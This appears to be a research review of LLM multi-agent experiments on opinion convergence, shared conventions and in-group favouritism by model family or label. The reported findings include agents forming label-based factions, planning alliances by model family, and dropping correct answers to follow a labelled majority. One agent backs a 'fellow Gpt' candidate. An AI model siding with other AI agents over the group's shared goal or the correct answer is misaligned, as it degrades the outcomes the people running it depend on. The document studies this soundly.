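Most fixed discussion groups lose their camps. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of 25 agents, with each group running on one of three small models. The agents debated abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of national politics for ten rounds. Each group also had a solo run for comparison, in which the same agents started with the same statements but then read only their own earlier replies.

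A separate model read each agent's text and scored its stance from −1 to 1. Disagreement was measured by the variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the group's mean. The variance is 0 when all agents agree completely and 1 when they split evenly between the two ends of the scale. The table shows the averages for solo runs and for three networks. Agents mostly read a few neighbours in the small-world network, and mostly read members of their own half in the two-block network.

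| Model | Round 1 | Round 10, alone | Round 10, everyone reads everyone | Round 10, small world | Round 10, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.660 | 0.423 | 0.068 | 0.154 | 0.092 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.554 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.175 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.156 |

In 98 of 108 runs, agents ended with less disagreement when they worked in groups than when the same agents worked alone. But disagreement also fell by 44% among the agents working alone, so without the solo runs, the researchers would have greatly overstated the effect of discussion.

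Nearly all of the loss in the solo runs happened between rounds 1 and 2. Only the round 1 prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 44% may come from dropping that instruction rather than from the model's own drift. The comparison between solo and group runs is more reliable because the prompts changed in the same way for both.

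Averaging does not explain where the groups ended up. The agents' opinions started out balanced around zero, so DeGroot's rule would have moved them to the middle. Instead, in 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had an opinion was on the same side, and in 21 of those the whole group ended at one extreme. Only two runs ended with at least seven agents holding firm opinions on each side.

Qwen groups remained the most divided and never reached complete agreement. Some of that division may be measurement error, because the model that scored the texts matched human judgement least well for Qwen, and random scoring errors make a united group look divided.

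Dividing the network into two blocks was not enough to create two camps. The blocks' average opinions clearly differed at the end of only one of 36 runs. Fadel and colleagues assigned agents to blocks without regard to their opinions, so each block began with a similar mix. Blocks that started with different opinions might have kept them, as Gemma's populations and some of Llama's did at high homophily.

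The team also tried three ways to slow the loss. In one, agents wrote a private answer before the public one, and the prompt told them how much to trust their own view. In another, agents had to reason from an observation about their role, such as nurse or shop owner.

The most effective method removed authors' names and grouped arguments by side. Each agent then answered twice, with the sides in opposite orders, and changed its stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. The software also brought back arguments from a side that had almost vanished and challenged agents that had stopped changing.

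Without these measures, a group lost half its variance by round 2.8 on average. The three methods delayed this to between round 3.6 and round 4.0. Those averages understate the benefit because they leave out runs in which the variance never halved. There were 17 to 24 such runs with each method, compared with three when none was used.

By round 10, the average variance was 0.226 with the most effective method, compared with 0.113 in discussion without it and 0.324 for agents alone. The method therefore preserved a little over half of the variance that discussion would otherwise have removed. It may do so mostly by making agents less likely to change their opinions, since an agent that gives two inconsistent answers keeps its old opinion. That would keep the agents divided without improving their reasons for disagreeing.

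### Single-model and mixed groups

If copies of one model pull each other towards the same view, a mixture of models might agree more slowly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single-model and mixed groups in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Each group had five agents. In the single-model groups, all five ran on GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large or DeepSeek V3, while the mixed group had one agent on each of these models. The agents started with five different attitudes, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and discussed a deliberately empty question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. A program scored the tone of each message.

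The single-model groups agreed faster and more predictably. The DeepSeek group followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly, while the Mistral group fitted it worst. The mixed group agreed more slowly, and its members had unequal influence. He and colleagues estimated the weights in DeGroot's rule and found that DeepSeek gave 76% of its weight to Qwen, 24% to Mistral and none to itself or the others.

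These weights don't reliably rank which models influence which. Each model had only one starting attitude in the mixed group, so its influence can't be separated from that of its attitude. Qwen, for example, started neutral, a position others might naturally move towards. In a second version, where the prompt also reminded agents of their first opinion, DeepSeek gave Qwen no weight and Mistral 66%. It is also hard to tell who is influencing whom when a group has nearly agreed.

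The slower agreement is more plausible, but it comes from a single mix of models and attitudes. It also doesn't show that mixed populations divide by model, because there was only one agent per model and so no two agents could have formed a camp around a shared one.

### Shared conventions and separate populations

Copies of one model can also form different groups if they never interact. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five turns, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.

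Every population settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on one letter. The winning letter varied between runs on the same model, although some letters won much more often than others.

The preference for certain letters could arise even when the model had none at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of first turns, which is consistent with chance. After a match, agents almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. But agents that had mismatched twice favored M on the third turn. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while those with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. As agents kept meeting, this small imbalance grew into a strong advantage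 for M.

Two isolated populations could therefore develop different conventions even with the same model and prompt. If each population has a 60% chance of settling on one of two letters and a 40% chance of settling on the other, the two would differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. With a 90% chance of settling on the first letter, that falls to 18%.

Chance matters less in large populations. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), the outcome of such a game becomes predictable above a certain group size and depends on where the group starts. Two large populations running the same model should therefore adopt different conventions only if they start from different points.

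Different starting points may also be enough to make opinions diverge. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates the majority's pull on an agent from the model's own bias. In tests with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's pull stayed about the same or grew as groups increased from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. If the majority's pull is strong enough, two isolated populations running on the same model could each settle on whichever opinion was most common at the start.

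Whether such differences would survive contact between populations probably depends on the model. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. With Llama 3, a 2% minority of these agents was enough to overturn the weaker convention, while with Llama 2 it took up to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention on their own. But the researchers did not let two populations with different conventions meet, and their agents could not avoid or penalise those that used the other letter.

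## Do agents side with others of their own model family?

In small experimental games, agents side with others of their own model family, but only when the prompt states which family each agent belongs to. They go by these labels even when the labels are false, so the favoritism comes mostly from the labels rather than the underlying model.

The most direct evidence comes from Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of nine, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. The agents had no personas and no private goals, and each group succeeded or failed as a whole.

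### Two games with a common goal

In Leader Election, every agent votes each round for a leader and may vote for itself. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes each round to remove another agent, and a removal needs about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for groups of 25.

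After voting, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice, who read them before the next round.

Del Giudice and colleagues varied only the information about model families in the prompt. Without labels, an agent saw a list of names such as "agent_0". With true labels, it saw "agent_0 (Qwen)" and also learned its own family. With shuffled labels, every agent had a false family name, which it and the others could see. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. The team ran each setting 50 times.

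The shuffled labels show whether agents recognised their own kind from the writing or relied on what the prompt told them.

### From votes to factions

To find the groups, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph, a network in which the link from agent A to agent B shows how often B voted as A had just voted:

weight(A → B) = messages from A after which B cast the same vote as A / all messages from A to B

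Suppose A writes to B after rounds 1, 2, 4 and 7. A votes for Cleo in rounds 1 and 2 and for Dan in rounds 4 and 7. B votes for Cleo in round 2, Eve in round 3, and Dan in rounds 5 and 8. B matches A's vote from the round before three times out of four, so the weight is 0.75.

The team used these weights to compare links within a label with links between labels. For the community-detection algorithm, they instead used the total number of matches in both directions. If B matched A's vote three times after messages from A, and A matched B's vote once after a message from B, their link would count as 3 + 1 = 4.

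The algorithm divides the agents into communities without seeing their labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measures how well the communities match the labels. Mutual information is how much knowing an agent's community tells you about its label, and AMI corrects it for chance:

AMI = (mutual information − amount expected by chance) / (maximum possible amount − amount expected by chance)

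A score of 1 means the communities and labels match exactly, and a score near 0 means they match no better than chance.

A high score can occur when agents write to more members of their own side than outsiders, even if they find both sides equally persuasive. If every agent adopts half of the votes it receives, for example, more matches will still occur within each side, and the algorithm may find two communities. The comparison of link weights has the same limitation because it counts pairs that had no contact as zero. Both measures therefore combine whom agents write to with whom they agree with. They still suit the question, since favouring one's own side in either way is part of what makes a faction.

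### The groups followed the announced family

Without labels, AMI ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 across all games and group sizes. With true labels it ranged from 0.24 to 0.76, and with shuffled labels from 0.18 to 0.69. The table gives the results for groups of nine with three agents from each family.

| What the agents saw | Grouping compared with the communities | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
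| No labels | Real families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True families | Real families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Announced families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled families | Real families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Colours matching real families | Colours | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | Real families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The same agents' votes matched the false families much better than the real ones. When labels were shuffled, AMI between the votes and the real families ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 across all group sizes. The highest values came from groups of nine split into families of four, three and two. Giving every agent in such a group a false label requires giving all the members of one family the same label, so the real and announced groupings overlap.

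In Exclusion, agents with shuffled colours formed almost perfectly separate groups, so agents don't need an opinion about Qwen or Gemma to split along a label.

The agents probably couldn't have detected a false label. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked four models which family they belonged to, the models named the right one in 35% of answers if the prompt had no label. If the prompt had a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

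In groups of 12 with true labels, about 60% of messages in Leader Election named a model family or developer, compared with none when the prompt had no labels. One Qwen agent whose prompt called it a GPT model switched its vote to another agent labeled GPT, explaining that "as a fellow Gpt agent" it should not weaken their influence by backing a Qwen candidate.

### The cost of taking sides

Labelled groups took longer and failed more often. The table compares groups without labels to groups with true labels. In the last two rows, the agents discussed difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's answer.

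| Game | Agents | Success | Average rounds | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
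| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

Across the first two games, Del Giudice and colleagues report 30% more rounds, 55% more tokens and a fall in success from 96% to 81%. The success figures leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels.

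The voting thresholds make factions especially disruptive. In a group of nine with three families of equal size, a leader needs seven votes, so one family can block the election by insisting on its own candidate, even if the other two vote together. With a simple majority, two families could have outvoted the third, and the same loyalty might have been much less disruptive.

On the science questions, groups could fail by choosing a leader with the wrong answer or no leader at all. One run shows how a label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. After hearing from two Qwen agents that shared the wrong answer, it adopted that answer too. The agent it had voted for then won the election.

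### Writing style and borrowed votes

Models of the same family might also have sided together because they write alike. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated how likely each agent's model was to write each of the other agents' messages. Messages from the same actual family were slightly more likely on average, regardless of which families were announced. Agents could therefore have picked up slight signs of a shared model, but they grouped by announced family instead.

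The team then calculated how likely an agent was to cast the same vote as each of its peers, given everything in its prompt at the time. Without labels, agents had almost no preference for votes from their own family. With true labels the preference was clear, and with shuffled labels it followed the family on the label.

These averages combine models that behaved differently. In Exclusion with 12 agents, Gemma preferred the votes of other Gemma agents even without labels, while GPT-OSS showed no such preference even with true labels. Gemma's result is the main sign that the underlying model has an effect of its own, but copies of Gemma may only tend to choose the same targets.

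Gemma also seems to strengthen the effect of labels. In groups of nine with true labels, AMI in Leader Election was 0.43 to 0.53 when Gemma could take part and 0.24 to 0.27 when it could not. But no single family is responsible for the effect, since Del Giudice and colleagues still found factions in every labelled setting when they repeated the games without Gemma.

### Were there really no incentives?

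Del Giudice and colleagues say that nothing in their games rewards agents for taking sides, which is true of the rules but less clear from the prompts. In the Leader Election prompt, the leader will speak for the group and pass on orders from humans, so an agent has some reason to want a leader like itself. The Exclusion prompt says "You WIN the game" if few enough agents remain, and that removed agents stop participating. It does not say that removed agents share in the win, so an agent might look for allies to avoid being removed.

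The label is also almost the only thing that distinguishes agents at the start. Agents have to choose someone, and "agent_3" and "agent_7" are equally good choices until they have said something. Siding with one's own label may be an attempt to coordinate, as when strangers who have to meet without a plan all go to the most famous place in town. This works badly here because each family has a different obvious choice.

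The lack of other information may strengthen the split, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If it did, labels should matter less when agents have better information. On the science questions, agents saw each other's answers and reasoning, yet AMI with true labels was still 0.28 to 0.40. That was lower than in Leader Election for groups of nine, but about the same for groups of 12.

### Which majority will a model follow?

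Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a simpler experiment that required no coordination, adapted from a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran on people in the 1950s. They gave 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families multiple-choice questions on logic, science and the lengths of lines. When a model answered correctly on its own, they asked it again in a new conversation that showed seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. The researchers had written those seven answers themselves.

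The study measured conformity as the percentage of questions on which a model abandoned its correct answer for the majority's wrong one. Only the peers' labels changed between conditions, not their answers. In some conditions, the prompt stated the model's real family and labelled all seven peers as members of that family or as GPT models. In others, it used arbitrary colour groups or described the peers as AI assistants or humans.

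| Label on the wrong majority | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same model family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Another family (GPT) | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Same colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |

Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4% with a same-family majority, but the rise was not statistically significant because of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. That model conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. Among the other 11 models, the rise was 4.4 points and clearly significant.

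The fall in conformity to 6.9% for a GPT majority was significant. But GPT was always the other family, so the models may have distrusted GPT in particular rather than outsiders in general. That is less likely to be the full explanation because an arbitrary colour label reduced conformity even more, to 4.2%.

The unlabelled baseline is also hard to interpret, because a model might assume that unnamed participants in a study are human, which would make the baseline not neutral. Comparing the two family labels avoids this problem. Models followed their own family's wrong answer 9.5 percentage points more often than GPT's.

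The models conformed less when they were asked to reason before answering. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most of the identity effects, since the family labels no longer differed significantly from the baseline. But conformity still differed significantly between the label for a model's own family and the GPT label, by 3.3 points, or about a third of the gap without reasoning.

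Reasoning may protect less against factions when there is no right answer. The agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games wrote long chains of reasoning, sometimes more than 10,000 characters in one turn, and still formed factions. Several agents counted the members of each model family and planned alliances in their messages and reasoning.

### When an outsider is right

Soffer and colleagues also had one of the seven peers give the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, the effect depended on the ally's label.

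When six peers from the model's own family gave a wrong answer, a correct answer from a GPT model raised conformity with the wrong answer from 16.4% to 21.6%. A correct answer from a peer in the model's own family made no clear difference against a same-family majority, but it reduced conformity with a GPT majority from 6.9% to 3.2%.

This may be because labels matter more when the model can see both labels at once, since seven identical labels give it nothing to compare. When the models reasoned first, the outsider's answer no longer increased conformity.

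Some labels also influenced models that had not been told they shared them. Soffer and colleagues described peers as having passed or not passed a safety check, and in some runs did not say whether the model itself had passed. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members had passed and 6.2% of the time when they had not. Even models told that they had not passed were more likely to follow peers who had (18.9%) than peers who had not (11.8%). An agent may therefore side with labeled peers because the label seems to indicate reliability, rather than because the agent shares it.

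### Similar personas as a group

On most agent networks, a persona is easier to see than a model family, and it can affect trust in a similar way. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 8B one-sentence personas, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning. Each agent then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. The peers had no group names, so the agent could judge similarity only from the persona descriptions.

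When both peers gave wrong answers, agents more often adopted the answer of the peer more similar to them. Lei and colleagues measured this preference as the rate at which agents adopted the similar peer's answer minus the rate at which they adopted the other peer's. They also varied how much more similar one peer was to the agent than the other. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's preference rose from 4 percentage points when the peers were almost equally similar to 21 points when the difference in similarity was largest. Qwen's rose from zero to 36 points.

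Having to choose between two peers seems to exaggerate the effect of similarity. When only one peer spoke, GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer 38% of the time if the peer was similar and 31% if it was different. For Qwen, the rates were 76% and 73%. Most of the influence therefore came from hearing any peer's answer, whether or not the peer was similar.

Similarity can also be confused with expertise. In the example Lei and colleagues give, the software engineer's similar peer is a data scientist and the different peer is an artist. A model might trust a data scientist more on exam questions regardless of its own persona. The agents' personas came from a large and varied collection, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

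Hiding the peers' personas brought the preference close to zero. Telling the agent to ignore similarity and judge only whether an answer was correct also reduced it, and worked better than two longer procedures that made the agent consider arguments from several points of view.

### Copying what the group does

All these effects could mean that a model told "you are Qwen" treats Qwen as its group, much as people identify with a team. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues instead that agents copy how they have seen groups behave.

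Chen placed agents in small societies, typically of eight, with two arbitrarily named groups such as Blue and Gold. Every agent in a society ran on the same model. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a log of what it had given and received. Chen then tested each agent with separate decisions, changing one condition at a time. The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

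Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the number it gives to an outsider. If an agent with no history gives 4 and 2 points and keeps the rest, its favouritism is 2. If an agent that remembers ten rounds gives 7 and 1, its favouritism is 6, and the effect of history is 6 − 2 = 4.

The label had a large effect only when the model could not keep points for itself. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give away all ten points, adding labels increased favouritism by 6.2 points, and history added almost nothing. When it could keep points, labels added 1.8 points and history added 3.8. Across the 12 OpenAI models that showed a large label effect when they had to give everything away, the median effect fell from about 6 points to 2 when they could keep points.

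The effect of history grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in two of the GPT-5.6 models, and it reached its maximum after about five in three other models. In GPT-4.1 and a few others, it was still growing between rounds 10 and 20. The effect also extended to strangers who had a group label but had never interacted with the agent.

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what agents were learning from their history. In one version each group favoured itself, in another everyone split points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a fourth, each group still favoured itself, but the particular insider on offer was stingy towards the agent and the outsider was generous. The table gives favouritism for six of the models. A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

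| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

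All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group favour it, which is hard to explain as loyalty. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the smallest OpenAI models still sided with the group, while 11 stronger models sided with the generous outsider.

Repaying past generosity explains at most part of the pattern. When Chen showed agents only what they had given, not what they had received, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their own group by at least 4.5 points. These agents seem to have copied their own earlier behaviour.

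GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally split the points evenly from the first round and never took sides, so they had only even splits to copy. When given an invented history of favouritism, they showed strong favouritism. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

The size of these effects depends on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore claims that history reliably produces favouritism only in the nine stronger OpenAI models, which showed it under all four wordings.

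### Identity or imitation?

If a label gives a model a group identity, the model should favour its group before seeing how anyone behaves, and keep favouring it even when the group's behaviour changes. If the model is instead imitating others, its favouritism should depend on the behaviour it has seen, growing with exposure and reversing when the group's behaviour reverses.

Chen's reversals strongly suggest that agents' apparent loyalty is imitation. So does another test, in which agents changed groups and later divided points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger from the new group, though some still said they preferred the old group.

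But imitation of past behaviour can't explain how the favouritism starts. Soffer and colleagues' models had no history with their peers, only a label and a list of answers. In one of the Exclusion games, an agent that had been told it was a Nemotron model considered coordinating with other Nemotron agents in the first round, before it had heard from anyone.

A plausible account combines the two. Models are trained on a great deal of text in which people trust insiders and distrust outsiders, so a label immediately creates a small bias, or a large one if nothing else distinguishes the options. Agents then copy the favouritism they see, which strengthens it. If agents happen to show little favouritism in the first few rounds, as with GPT-6 Astra, the bias doesn't grow. This account could be true whether or not the model has anything like a sense of belonging.

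Nobody has tested this account in groups that mix model families. Del Giudice and colleagues scored each run as a whole, so their results don't show whether the factions were there from the start or grew round by round. Chen tested the effect of history, but the groups had arbitrary names and all the agents in a society shared a model. To test the two explanations directly, researchers could give Qwen and Gemma agents an invented history in which each family favours the other. If the agents copied that history, family loyalty would be a poor explanation for the factions.

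### What to expect on an open network

Suppose every profile on Moltbook displayed the agent's model family. If agents identify with their family, a new Claude agent should prefer replying to other Claude agents from its first day. Wiping its memory should have little effect on this preference, and changing the family named in its prompt should change which family it favors.

If agents favour their own model family mostly by imitating others, new agents should show only a slight preference, which would grow where they see other agents favouring their own families. Two forums with the same mix of models might develop differently, with strong family groups in one and none in the other. Wiping agents' memories should weaken the groups, at least until the agents see more favouritism.

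Either way, agents have to know their own model family and be able to tell other agents' families. Few Moltbook agents name their model family, even when they introduce themselves, and an agent whose prompt doesn't name its model may not know its own family. Agents can also only imitate favouritism they can see. Moltbook doesn't show who cast each vote, so agents there would have to learn favouritism mainly from replies.

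The games also differ from a network in ways that probably make labels matter more. Agents in the games had to vote and choose sides, while a Moltbook agent can ignore a thread or approve of both sides. The games put the label next to every name and gave agents little else to judge by. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the peers gave only a letter, whereas a post may contain several paragraphs of argument. Agents on a network also have personas, names and interests, and experiments that swapped personas and memories have shown how strongly these can affect behaviour. A Claude agent that writes poetry might identify more with a GPT poet than with a Claude trading bot.

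The version of Chen's game with the largest label effect may be the more realistic one in one respect. Agents in that version give away points they can't keep, and an agent likewise gives up nothing when it upvotes. The large effect, which Chen treats as misleading, may therefore be a fair guide to how agents vote when a label is prominent. Unlike the points, though, upvotes aren't scarce, and an agent can give one to everybody. Replies are a closer match, since an agent writes only a few each time it wakes and has to choose who gets them.

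Group size also matters, because on a site with thousands of active agents, a model family would contain mostly strangers. Del Giudice and colleagues' factions had at most nine members, and agents could see the whole group in one list. Labels can extend favouritism to strangers, as they did in Chen's societies, so large family groups are possible. But they would be harder to recognise, because models also differ in the subjects and habits that their long conversations settle into. Claude agents might reply to one another because they enjoy, or at least keep producing, the same kind of discussion. None of these experiments put different model names on identical posts in an open forum, which would separate that explanation from favouritism.
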